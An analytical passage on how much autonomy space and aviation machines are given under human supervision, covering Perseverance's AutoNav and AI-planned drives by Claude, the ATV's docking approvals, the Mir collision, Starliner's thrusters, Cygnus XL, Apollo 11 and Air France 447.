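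The person in charge of the planning shift, the Tactical Uplink Lead, can still refuse a request. In *My first day roving on Mars*, a trainee recalls a shift when a large rock lay in the rover's way. A scientist asked whether the rover could raise its arm and drive over it. "Too risky," the lead replied. The arm bobs around when a rover crosses a big rock, and the team had only the previous day's pictures to judge by. They decided to drive up to the rock, stop and take better pictures.

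That shift ended with a walk-through of the whole plan, with people calling out "check!" Perseverance's planners hold a similar reconciliation meeting. Lydia Kivrak, a student collaborator at the University of Florida, writes that the plan is locked by then and that the note-taker's day lasts about six hours. All the daily teams report to a mission manager, who can presumably hold back a plan that the other teams would approve. The large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network then transmit the commands to Mars.

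Once the rover sets off, nobody can normally intervene until the next transmission, whereas an operator could redirect REMUS during a dive. Mindell prefers designs that let a person direct the machine while it works, but this is not possible on Mars. Commands must therefore pass through the approval chain beforehand, and people redirect the rover between days.

This arrangement wastes time on Mars. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's evening comes later each day for its planners. If the rover's data arrives late in their day, they must either work through the night or leave the rover without a new plan for its next morning. Engineers call these days restricted sols because the rover must not do anything that would make the latest data useless, such as driving away. Gaines and colleagues interviewed 13 members of Curiosity's team, who named restricted sols among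 the main obstacles to getting more done.

Operators can save some time by approving several days of commands together. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2022 Perseverance drove 699.9 metres over three sols without anyone confirming where it had stopped each night. A robotics team of about 50 people, most of whom also had other roles, supported the rover.

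### What the rover decides alone

Perseverance's planners choose waypoints, fixed positions along a route, and usually let the rover find its own way between them. Its self-driving system, AutoNav, takes pairs of images as the rover drives and builds a height map of the ground within 30 metres. It then checks possible paths for tilt, drops under the wheels and clearance beneath the body, picks one, and repeats this as the rover advances. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that the rover crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed.

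AutoNav judges the shape of the ground, so it can miss hazards such as soft ground. Planners draw keep-out zones around these, and the rover has to know where it is to avoid them. It tracks its movement by comparing successive images, but the errors add up. To allow for this, its software enlarges the keep-out zones as the drive goes on, until no path looks safe and the drive ends. Newer software lets the rover compare its surroundings with a map made from orbit, which can reduce the uncertainty in its position to a metre or two.

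By 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven more than 45 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) says the rover used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 per cent of that distance, compared with about 5 per cent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) puts Curiosity's share at about 6.2 per cent.

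The 90 per cent is a generous figure. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, break down the first 30 kilometres or so, up to September 2024:

| What the rover did | Share of distance |
|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and chose its own path around hazards | 75% |
| Followed a planned path, ready to stop before a hazard | 0.6% |
| Followed a planned path and built a map, but did not use it | 15% |
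| Followed a planned path and used images only to track its movement | 8% |
| Followed a planned path without using images | 1% |

The "over 90%" figure is the sum of the first three rows. But in the third row, the rover was only drawing a map while it followed a path that people had chosen. The share in which it steered itself was 75 per cent, still about twelve times Curiosity's figure.

In this one function, driving, autonomy has grown a great deal over two decades of field service, as the supposed myth of linear progress would predict. Speed seems to be an important reason. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can examine the ground without stopping. Verma and colleagues write that operators often choose AutoNav because it is about as fast as the alternatives. Bradshaw and colleagues gave NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of people relying too little on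 a competent machine, but the rovers' operators may also have avoided autonomous driving because it was slower.

JPL held AutoNav back at first, which fits Mindell's weaker claim that people add approvals when the stakes are real. For the first 50 sols, the rover followed directed drives of at most about 30 metres from its starting point. Engineers then introduced the visual driving software in nine tests. In the earliest tests, the rover ran the new software but ignored its results. AutoNav first drove on ground with no obstacles, and for its second drive the engineers put the waypoint behind a large rock. They took these steps because a fault in hazard avoidance could pose "irreversible risk to the rover". After the tests, they gave AutoNav more freedom.

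In March 2024 Perseverance entered ground so rough that AutoNav, its self-driving software, could not find a path its settings allowed. For two months people planned the drives instead, going only as far as they could safely see. These drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 for AutoNav. In response, engineers raised the steepest tilt AutoNav could plan for from 16 degrees to 20, and later to 24 after running thousands of simulated drives. They kept a separate limit that stops the rover if it actually tilts beyond 25 degrees.

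The rover relies on preset limits to stop it, instead of a person with a stop button. While it moves, its software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second and for several others about once per metre. In 2022, planners had told Perseverance to stop if its wheel slip, the share of the wheels' turning that produces no forward movement, exceeded 60 per cent. On a sandy ripple it had crossed four months earlier, it measured 65.5 per cent slip and stopped after 20 metres of a planned 200.

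Three sols later the planners allowed up to 90 per cent slip in any single measurement, but a second limit, on average slip, stopped the rover again. They then changed all the slip settings to suit the sand. On the third attempt, a week after the first, the rover crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres. The software had applied its limits correctly both times, but people on Earth had to judge that those limits were too strict for that ripple.

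Perseverance also makes some scientific choices. A program called AEGIS picks targets from wide-angle images for SuperCam, an instrument that examines rocks from a distance, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*. James Kinsey came to oppose similar choices by undersea vehicles, but a poor choice by AEGIS has much smaller consequences. If it picks a dull rock, the mission loses an observation, but the rover stays where its operators expect it to be.

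### The drives planned by AI

In December 2025 JPL also automated the choice of waypoints. Its engineers gave the task to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied orbital images and data on the ground's slope, and identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in a specialised language called Rover Markup Language.

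The engineers ran these commands through a virtual copy of Perseverance, checking more than 500,000 variables for problems such as hazards along the route. When they reviewed the plans, they made only small changes. In a narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

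JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives a different impression, stating that the AI created a safe route "without the input of human route planners". Kuthunur's press article, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, said that AI could plan such routes "without manual input". JPL's wording may be true of Claude's first version, but not of the corrected route that engineers sent to Mars. Anthropic's account is more believable on this point because the company had more reason to leave out corrections to its own product's work.

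The accounts also differ on what information Claude had. JPL says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, whereas Anthropic says that the drivers had ground-level pictures that Claude lacked. This matters for the design of the review because the engineers improved the route using information that the planner did not have. Reviewers with only the orbital images might have approved the original route. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says whether the rover would have had trouble with it.

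Claude planned the route at about level 5 on the ten-level scale, action by consent, so people still decided whether to send the rover. After they approved the route, AutoNav steered the rover between the waypoints, choosing the exact path as it does on other drives. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options AutoNav was evaluating from moment to moment on 10 December.

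Two successful drives show that the method can work, but not how often it would fail. The engineers estimated that Claude would halve the time they spend planning routes, but this is a forecast that Anthropic published. Neither account compares Claude's routes with ones that people drew for the same ground.

AI route planning does not seem to have become routine since then. In October 2026, ten months after the drives, JPL still described AutoNav as steering between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". JPL's more recent results concern another kind of AI planning, done on the rover itself.

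Perseverance has used a program called On Board Planner since 5 October 2023, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. Before then, the operators fixed the time of each activity in advance. They could not predict exactly how long a task would take or how cold the equipment would be, so they allowed extra time. Whenever they allowed too much, the rover sat idle (JPL slides, 2025). The new program adjusts the schedule based on current conditions and the actual length of each activity. If equipment warms up sooner than expected, for instance, the rover can start the next job early. The change raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

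On Board Planner has arguably reduced human control more than Claude did. Claude's route had to pass a review before the drive, but On Board Planner changes the timetable after the review. People now approve the activities and the conditions for carrying them out, instead of the exact times.

According to other JPL slides, however, many of the program's capabilities "were not, and will not be" switched on for Perseverance. The engineers wanted a version that would work with existing operations without overburdening the operators or taking too long to develop. This is a clear case of people limiting a robot's autonomy in the field, but the reasons given in the slides are practical and don't include danger.

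### A machine that nobody can repair

Engineers can send new software to Mars, but they cannot replace a wheel or pull a rover out of the sand. Spirit landed in 2004 for a mission of 90 sols and was still working five years later. In 2009 it got stuck in sand and never got out. It could not move to a slope that would tilt its solar panels towards the low winter sun, and it did not survive the Martian winter of 2010.

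The loss of Spirit is a good argument for caution but a weaker one for human control. People planned the rover's routes, and it used AutoNav for only a small part of its driving, yet human review did not keep it out of the sand. The loss shows that the stakes are uneven, since operators may lose all of a rover's remaining days by being too bold but only one day by being too careful.

The same reasoning led JPL to stop driving Perseverance for about two weeks in early 2024. Rocks had jammed its steering, and several times a brake had closed while its motor was still turning too fast. This can damage both the brake and the motor, so engineers allow each motor only five such events in its lifetime. One motor had already had three in 156 sols. The rover had travelled more than the 20 kilometres its designers had required, but JPL thought it might still help bring samples back to Earth. The engineers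 traced the fault to a design in which pairs of brakes shared a control channel. They changed nine software settings and started driving again.

A rover in trouble can usually stop and wait for advice, whereas a spacecraft approaching a crewed station needs go or no-go decisions while it is moving. But waiting can also be risky for a rover. In 2021 Perseverance lowered a small helicopter, Ingenuity, to the ground beneath it and then had to drive away so that Ingenuity could start charging within 26 hours. Otherwise the helicopter would not have survived the following night.

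The planners therefore switched off several checks that might have stopped the rover unnecessarily on flat ground. They also let its software clear certain errors and try again without human approval. They did not allow this for faults that could endanger the rover, such as a broken mechanism, because the main mission mattered more to them than the helicopter. The plan worked. The planners gave the rover more autonomy because the helicopter was irreplaceable and waiting for human approval could have destroyed it.

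### What five professionals said about autonomy

How much freedom a space robot gets depends on more than engineering. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals, each from a different company, in November 2023. The interviewees had experience with rovers, robots in orbit and human spaceflight.

Some of their reasons were technical. Long signal delays and limited capacity for sending data home push designers towards autonomy. One participant described a mission with a delay of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes, which leaves no time to ask anyone. The weak computers available for spacecraft discourage autonomy because they cannot run the most demanding software. Several participants also planned to keep new robots under closer human control until they had tested them enough in space, as JPL did with AutoNav.

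They disagreed about whether autonomy was worth its cost. One said that building it could mean "spending $100 to save a nickel", and called humans the cheapest computers. Another thought the investment would pay off well in the long run, because keeping trained staff ready for rare events is expensive. Both could be right, since a company can spread the cost of software over many missions but has to recover it from a single mission if the robot is unique.

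The participants' comments on trust fit least well with the view that human control is mainly a safety measure. One worried about operators "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. The same person had given astronauts tasks the system did not need them to do, so that they would feel involved in a long mission. Another participant's company let people abort an operation to increase trust in its system, even though aborting at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous.

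Five interviews are too few to show how common such decisions are. Most of the participants were managers or executives with engineering backgrounds, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so the people whose control was in question were barely represented. A single researcher did the initial coding and sorted the answers into themes. Even so, the abort example is enough to show that a company can add a human intervention point for reassurance while knowing that it may increase the risk.

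Smith and colleagues conclude from these accounts that considerations such as cost and human factors should take precedence "even when human involvement is unnecessary or poses additional risk to the mission". The interviews show why managers make that choice, but they do not justify it. If an abort button makes a mission more dangerous, its designers could gain trust more safely by showing operators what the machine is doing and limiting when the button works. Smith and colleagues recommend something close to this elsewhere in the paper, asking for systems that explain themselves and for direct intervention only when necessary.

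## Spacecraft approaching the International Space Station

A cargo ship arriving at the International Space Station has less time to wait for advice than a Mars rover, and a mistake could kill the astronauts on board the station. The station orbits the Earth at about 28,000 kilometres per hour. A visiting spacecraft has to match that speed so closely that the two meet at a few centimetres per second, because a harder impact could puncture the hull and let out the air.

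People can supervise a spacecraft approaching the station far more closely than a deep-sea dive or a drive on Mars, because signals from the ground arrive within a second or so and the astronauts can watch the approach on a screen. Russia's Progress cargo ships and Soyuz capsules normally dock automatically, but a cosmonaut can take over if something goes wrong. SpaceX's Crew Dragon also docks itself, and its crew can take over too.

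The European Space Agency (ESA) decided against manual control for its Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship of nearly 21 tonnes. In ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005), Richard Chase, the engineer in charge of its safety, explained that it had "no manual capability as a back-up". Astronauts and ground controllers could stop the ATV or send it away, but they could not fly it.

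### The approach, step by step

The first ATV, Jules Verne, docked on 3 April 2008. It approached the station in stages, staying at a fixed distance at each hold point until controllers told it to continue. The table follows the timetable in ESA's *ATV-1 Jules Verne operations* (2008), with times in French summer time.

| Position | Time | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| 39 km behind the station, 5 km below | until the "go" | The ATV waited for permission to begin. |
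| 30 km behind, 5 km below | | It made radio contact with the station. |
| 15.5 km behind, 5 km below | 13:17 | It began climbing towards the station's orbit, steering by satellite positioning. |
| 3.5 km behind, 100 m above | 14:04 to 14:36 | Its lights came on, and a Russian radar gave the crew a separate measurement of its position. |
| 249 m behind | 15:16 to 15:52 | It switched to laser instruments that measured its distance and direction from the station. |
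| 19 m behind | 16:13 to 16:29 | It switched to close-range measurements and lined up with the docking port. |
| 11 m behind | 16:31 to 16:37 | It waited for the last "go". |
| Docking port | 16:40 | The station captured it. |

The ATV was scheduled to spend 90 of its final 203 minutes holding still at its last four stops. Controllers used this time to check the instruments for the next stage before the ATV depended on them. Finding a faulty laser at 249 metres would delay docking by an hour or two, but a fault at two metres could kill people. Jules Verne docked at 16:45, five minutes behind schedule.

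Before each stage, a flight director holds a go or no-go poll, asking the people responsible for each system whether it is ready. For the ATV, approval involved three countries. A team of 60 in Toulouse directed the spacecraft. According to ESA's *Jules Verne*, the team needed authorisation from Moscow because the ATV docked with the Russian part of the station, while Houston coordinated the work because it was responsible for the station as a whole. The astronauts also had to agree before Toulouse sent the ATV over the last few metres.

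This is action by consent, because the ATV stayed where it was if nobody answered. The controllers had flight rules, a manual of decisions made in advance for particular situations, so they did not have to work out every answer on the day. To write it, engineers spent a long time imagining and testing combinations of failures. ESA's *Flight rules* explains that Toulouse wrote the rules for the ATV's solo flight, but all three control centres shared the rules for the approach. Instead of the manual, the astronauts had a checklist, like an airline pilot's, with the few rules that required them to act.

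### Where a dead spacecraft would drift

For most of the approach, the ATV's route protected the station. A spacecraft in a lower orbit goes round the Earth faster, so from 5 kilometres below, the ATV gained about 8.5 metres on the station every second without using its engines. Spaceflight Now's *ATV/Jules Verne Rendezvous and Docking Timeline* (2008) allowed 46 minutes for the 23.5 kilometres between the 39-kilometre and 15.5-kilometre points, which gives the same speed. If the ATV had lost all power on this stretch, it would have passed about 5 kilometres beneath the station and carried on ahead of it.

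The hold point at 3.5 kilometres was 100 metres higher than the station. A spacecraft in a higher orbit moves more slowly, so a disabled ATV would have fallen behind the station and drifted away.

From 249 metres the ATV flew almost straight at the docking port, but early in this stage it would still have fallen back before reaching the station if its thrusters had failed. A forward push raises a spacecraft's orbit, which slows its progress around the Earth. Without further thrust, the spacecraft keeps moving forward at first, then rises and falls back. Before falling back, it gains roughly the distance it would have covered in seven minutes at its starting speed. At 40 centimetres per second, its speed early in this stage, the ATV would have gained about 170 metres and ended up some 80 metres short. By the end of the stage, it had slowed to 7 centimetres per second and would have gained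 only about 30 metres. That was enough to reach the station from the last two hold points, so at that range something had to push the ATV away to prevent a collision.

### Who could stop the ATV

The astronauts had a video screen and a panel of 16 buttons. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands they could give. HOLD stopped the ATV where it was, and RETREAT sent it back to an earlier hold point. ESCAPE sent it away from the station. ABORT did the same using separate software and hardware, in case the main computers had failed. Controllers in Toulouse could also interrupt the approach, even if the astronauts saw nothing wrong, and the ATV's own computers could break it off without human approval.

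The ATV therefore needed permission from several people to come closer, but only one person or computer had to act to send it away. On the ten-level scale, it worked at about level 5 when approaching and level 7 or higher when escaping. This arrangement makes sense because an unnecessary escape wastes propellant and perhaps a day or two, while a mistaken approach could destroy the station.

ESA nevertheless limited when the crew should use this power. If something went wrong while the ATV was more than 20 metres away, their main job was to report it to the ground, where controllers could see much more of the spacecraft's data. Within 20 metres, they were to press ESCAPE themselves if the ATV left its approach corridor. The ATV would have taken almost five minutes to cover those last 20 metres at its planned speed, though a faulty spacecraft might have come in faster.

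ESA tested the commands on two practice approaches before the docking. On 29 March the astronauts sent HOLD and RETREAT to check the link, without moving the ATV, and controllers in Toulouse then ordered an escape from 3.5 kilometres. Two days later the ATV came within 11 metres of the station. The crew sent it back to 19 metres and then, after controllers in Moscow gave approval, ordered it to escape.

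### Safe after two failures

ESA required the ATV to remain safe for the crew after any two failures, and to be able to complete its mission after one. Engineers call this fault tolerance. The main computer had three identical processing chains, so two could outvote a faulty third. But identical chains running the same software can all fail in the same way, so ESA added an independent computer to monitor the main one and take over in an emergency. The astronaut Jean-François Clervoy, who advised the ATV programme, compared this backup to a pilot "hidden inside the main satellite". It had its own software, batteries, sensors and thrusters, and shared only the propellant.

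ESA was inconsistent about what the astronauts added to the ATV's safety. In 2005 it stated that their monitoring was not an extra layer of safety for the ATV's design, which met the requirements without it, but it later described the astronauts as an extra layer. ESA gave a good reason for the monitoring in 2005, which was that the crew provided some assurance against failures that the safety analysis might have missed. Engineers cannot design specific protection against a failure they have not thought of, but an astronaut can still see that the ATV is off course. ESA also wrote that monitoring let the crew keep "high authority over the unmanned vehicle", so reassurance was part of the purpose. The ATV's buttons were a better compromise than the risky abort that Smith and colleagues heard about in their interviews, because ESA had tested the manoeuvres and told the crew when to use them.

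The ATV fits the weaker form of Mindell's claim about history, which concerns added approvals, but fits the stronger form poorly. ESA made the ATV more autonomous than Progress in one important respect, handling its own faults, and presented this as the way to keep the crew safe.

ESA's engineers predicted a 99 per cent chance of a successful docking. All five ATVs docked, but five flights are too few to show that the prediction was right. A spacecraft with only a 90 per cent chance of docking on each flight would succeed five times in a row 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). It would take about 300 flights without a failure to be reasonably confident that the chance was at least 99 per cent.

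### The 1997 collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering a Progress cargo ship towards it by remote control. Russian managers were testing whether crews could dock the ships by hand, which might make an expensive automatic system unnecessary. The radar that normally measured the ship's distance and speed was switched off. Tsibliyev had to judge both from the television picture sent by a camera on the Progress, in which Mir was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates searched for the ship through the windows but spotted it too late.

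The Progress came in too fast, hit a solar panel and punctured a module called Spektr. As the air leaked out, the crew disconnected the cables that ran through Spektr's hatchway and sealed off the module. This saved the station but cut off the electricity from Spektr's panels. A similar test in March had also gone wrong, and the ship had flown past Mir.

Tsibliyev could direct the Progress at every moment, as Mindell argues a human operator should be able to. But he lacked the measurements he needed to do it well, and there was no independent computer to send the ship away when he misjudged its speed. People on the ground had chosen to run the test under those conditions, so it would be unfair to blame the accident on his piloting alone. Russian crews have docked other Progress ships by hand after the automatic system failed, so the collision doesn't show that manual control is useless. It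 is better evidence that operators need good information. The astronauts who watched the ATV had less control over it than Tsibliyev had over the Progress, but they had a separate measurement of its distance and speed.

### Starliner's failing thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Boeing's *Starliner’s skippers reflect on successful flight test* (2022) explains that NASA flight controllers plan and run Starliner missions for the company. As the capsule approached the station, its fault-detection software shut down five thrusters one after another. Starliner could then not move forward, had trouble controlling its orientation, and was "no longer capable of docking" unless some of the thrusters came back, according to NASA's investigation report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

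The crew and controllers could try to recover the thrusters and dock, back away and try again, or return to Earth at once. They got four of the five working again, and Starliner docked. Jared Isaacman, who later became NASA's administrator, wrote to the agency's staff that "flight rules were appropriately challenged", in a letter reprinted by NASASpaceflight (2026). The investigators agreed with the decision, concluding that backing away or returning to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse and put the astronauts in greater danger.

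Flight rules usually treat moving away from the station as the safe choice, and for an uncrewed ship like the ATV it is. But Starliner's crew would have been leaving the nearest refuge in a capsule whose thrusters were failing. This is a strong argument for letting people waive a rule when the facts no longer fit the assumptions behind it. The investigators knew that the docking had succeeded, which makes any decision look wiser. But they were harsh about almost everything else NASA had done, so their approval of this decision carries some weight.

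NASA had made another exception for the same thrusters before launch, and the investigators condemned that one. Some of the thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights. Tests before the first of those flights, in 2019, had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the problem. Isaacman wrote that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced discussions of risk. Repeated launch dates had also worn people down. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch.

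Both exceptions relied on human judgement about the same hardware, but in very different circumstances. During the approach, every option was dangerous, and the crew and controllers could see how the thrusters responded when they tried them again. Before launch, with nobody yet in orbit, waiting was a safe alternative, though it would have cost money and caused embarrassment.

The failures also showed a weakness in measuring safety by counting spare parts. A spare thruster protects well against a random fault, but much less well if heat and a shared design can disable several thrusters at once. In a September 2026 update, NASA attributed the failures to heat around the thrusters combined with features of their design. ESA had reduced this kind of risk in the ATV by using different equipment in its backup system.

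After the capsule docked, NASA and Boeing took nearly three months to decide how the astronauts should get home. According to the investigators' findings in SpaceQ (2026), it was unclear who had the authority to decide, because NASA's commercial crew programme, its station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the decision came up. Some engineers felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. In effect, they thought action by consent had turned into action by exception, whereas at an ATV hold point, doubt was a reason to stay put.

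NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024. During the descent, a thruster on the crew module failed. According to the report, losing the one remaining backup "would have resulted in a loss of crew" had anyone been aboard. Keeping the astronauts on the station was therefore a sound decision, though NASA and Boeing had gone about it badly. Wilmore and Williams came home in a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

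In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The agency plans to fly Starliner without a crew in December 2026 or January 2027 and with astronauts by 2028. On the uncrewed flight, controllers will apply stricter performance limits near the station, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight*.

### Cygnus XL's early shutdowns

On 16 September 2025, software on Northrop Grumman's Cygnus XL cargo ship shut down the ship's main engine early during two burns meant to raise its orbit. NASA postponed the arrival planned for the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman postpone Cygnus XL arrival to ISS following propulsion issue* (2025). Engineers then had to decide whether the engine was faulty or the software was too cautious.

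Engineers concluded that the cause was Cygnus XL's software, in which a "conservative safeguard", as NASA described it, had triggered an early warning and a safe shutdown. They made the fault detection less sensitive, Spaceflight Now reported, and planned a new series of burns. The spacecraft reached the station on 18 September, a day late, with more than 11,000 pounds of supplies. Cygnus does not dock itself, so astronauts catch it with the station's robotic arm.

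Perseverance's planners similarly relaxed its wheel-slip limits after the rover stopped on a sandy ripple. The limit on Cygnus XL was still a sensible starting point. The spacecraft was a new, larger version of Cygnus, and a false alarm caused a one-day delay, whereas running a damaged engine could have meant losing all the cargo.

Both Starliner's crew and Cygnus XL's engineers overrode software that had shut down part of a propulsion system. Starliner's thrusters really were failing, and using them again was the least dangerous choice. Cygnus XL was still far from the station and could safely coast, so its engineers had time to look for the cause before they changed anything. Shutting down an engine close to the station is not always safe, because if a similar safeguard cut off the thrusters while a spacecraft was backing away from the last few metres, it could keep drifting towards the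 station.

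## Pilots and flight computers in the Apollo 11 landing and the loss of Air France 447

The astronauts monitoring ESA's cargo ship could stop it or send it away but were not expected to fly it, whereas a pilot may have to take over the flying, sometimes within seconds. Two such handovers are central to Mindell's case for keeping people in control. In July 1969, Neil Armstrong took over part of the flying from the Apollo 11 lunar module's computer shortly before it landed on the Moon. In June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected at night over the Atlantic, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly.

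### How Armstrong used the computer

During the Apollo 11 landing, Armstrong moved the computer from a highly automatic mode to a less automatic one but did not switch it off, according to *Digital Apollo*, Mindell's history of the Apollo computers. In the popular version of the story, he saw that the computer was taking him towards a crater, so he switched it off and landed by hand.

In the first mode, the computer worked out a path to a target landing site, and tilted the spacecraft and adjusted the engine to follow it. The computer could not detect boulders, but it displayed a number, and Armstrong could see the target by looking past the matching mark on his window. If he didn't like the spot, he could nudge his hand controller to move the target, and the computer would work out a new path. Mindell compares this to moving a cursor around the Moon.

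Armstrong could see the crater and its boulders. In the last couple of hundred metres, he chose a mode in which the computer no longer aimed at a particular spot. He set the spacecraft's tilt with his right hand, and the computer fired small thrusters to hold it. Tilting the spacecraft let him use some of the engine's thrust to travel sideways or forwards. Each click of a switch under his left hand changed the rate of descent by one foot per second, and the computer adjusted the engine to match. He flew past the crater and boulders and landed on smoother ground.

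The computer therefore did the fast, continual balancing all the way down, while Armstrong decided where to go and how quickly to descend. Engineers call this fly-by-wire, because the pilot's stick sends a request to a computer instead of moving the controls directly. Mindell says that Armstrong's second mode was fairly similar to how pilots fly Airbus airliners today.

During the descent, the computer raised five alarms because it had more work than it could finish. Part of the overload came from a radar that the landing did not need. The programmers had prepared for overloads, so the computer restarted, kept the tasks that steered the spacecraft and dropped less important ones. Flight controllers in Houston had drawn up a list of these alarms after one controller unnecessarily called off a simulated landing. They told the crew to continue.

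Mindell thinks Apollo shows that better computing can give a pilot more control. Apollo's engineers first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home, but they built a carefully designed mix of instruments and controls. The computer was so advanced that its production used 60 per cent of US output of integrated circuits for a couple of years. Soviet spacecraft of the time had analogue computers, yet they were more automatic than Apollo and left their crews fewer decisions.

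The American and Soviet programmes differed in much more than their computers, which weakens the comparison between them. Many of the American astronauts were former test pilots who wanted a real part in the flying, and their influence may explain as much of the difference between the programmes as the technology does. Apollo also doesn't show that people will always be better than computers at choosing where to land. In 2013 China's uncrewed Chang'e 3 hovered about 100 metres above the Moon, scanned the ground for hazards and chose a landing spot by itself.

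### The space shuttle's landing display

NASA's space shuttle returned from orbit as a glider, so its commander had only one attempt at landing. The shuttle had an automatic landing system, but no crew ever let it complete a landing. On the third mission, in 1982, the system flew part of the approach before the commander, Jack Lousma, took over near the ground. Mindell says the pilots disliked the idea of automatic landing, much as the lunar astronauts had.

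NASA still used the system's calculations. Commanders looked at the runway through a head-up display, a glass plate that shows symbols on top of the view outside. The automatic landing system generated one symbol showing where the shuttle was going and another showing where it should be going, and commanders steered with a hand controller to follow them.

According to Mindell, some airlines have also moved from automatic landing, which he calls brittle and stressful, towards head-up displays. Pilots with these displays can follow the same procedure in any weather, so on every clear day they practise the skills they will need in fog. But he gives no accident figures for the two methods, so his examples show what some pilots and airlines preferred, not which method is safer.

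The Soviet Union's shuttle, Buran, landed automatically with nobody on board on its only spaceflight, in 1988. One landing is little evidence of reliability, but it means NASA kept its commanders flying by choice. Having a person follow a computer's guidance also has a weakness, because a pilot who has learned to trust the guidance may follow it even when bad data has made it wrong. This may have happened on flight 447.

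### The last minutes of flight 447

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It measured its airspeed with pitot tubes, small probes that face into the oncoming air. Shortly after two in the morning, ice crystals probably blocked them. French investigators at the BEA reconstructed the sequence almost to the second from the flight recorders, which were recovered from the seabed in 2011. The table gives the main events in universal time.

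| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 02:00 | The captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The co-pilot on the right took the controls and raised the nose. |
| 02:10:16 | The co-pilot on the left said, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 02:10:36 | The speed on the left-hand display became correct again. The aircraft had climbed from 35,000 feet to about 37,000. |
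| 02:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot increased thrust and kept raising the nose. |
| about 02:11:06 | All three speed displays agreed again, at 185 knots. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returned. The stall warning stopped at about this time, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute. |
| about 02:12:17 | The pilot lowered the nose, and the stall warning started again. |
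| 02:14:28 | The recording ended as the aircraft hit the sea. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. An A330's flight-control computers normally protect against stalls by limiting the pilot's commands so that the nose cannot be raised too far, a mode Airbus calls normal law. When the speed measurements on flight 447 disagreed, the computers switched to alternate law, which lacks this protection. The pilots lost the autopilot, reliable airspeed readings and stall protection at almost the same moment.

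The iced sensors recovered quickly. According to the BEA, the left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right-hand one for no more than 61. By the time all three matched, the aircraft was near the top of its climb and had lost about 90 knots since the autopilot disconnected. It then stalled and fell for more than three minutes with its engines working and its controls responding to the pilots. Near the end, its nose was still 16 degrees above the horizon.

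The stall warning added to the confusion. It depended on measurements of the angle at which the air met the wings, and the aircraft's computers rejected those measurements whenever the indicated speed fell below 60 knots. The warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped for this reason, although the stall was getting worse. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. A crew who didn't know how the warning worked could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

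The co-pilot who was not flying had noticed the climb early and asked his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged that his corrections were imprecise but would have been enough in the short term. He took control at 02:11:37, but the other pilot took it back almost at once, and neither announced the change. The captain had left no specific instructions for crossing the storm area, and the crew had not been trained to fly as two co-pilots with one acting as relief captain.

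The BEA blamed the pilots' inappropriate control inputs, their failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure and their failure to recognise the stall. It also asked why the crew had acted as they did. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed readings there. The computers had detected that the readings disagreed, but the central display showed no clear message about this. The flight director, which shows steering guidance much as the shuttle's display did, disappeared and came back several times. The BEA thought that the flight director's indications might have encouraged the pilot to believe he was doing the right thing.

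More broadly, the investigators criticized how the industry had planned for such failures. Designers had assumed that pilots would first get the aircraft under control, then diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. The crew of flight 447 did not get the aircraft under control, so they never reached the procedure. Other crews had also lost their speed readings without applying the procedure, but neither the airlines nor the regulators had learned enough from those flights. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this type of probe, and Air France had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash.

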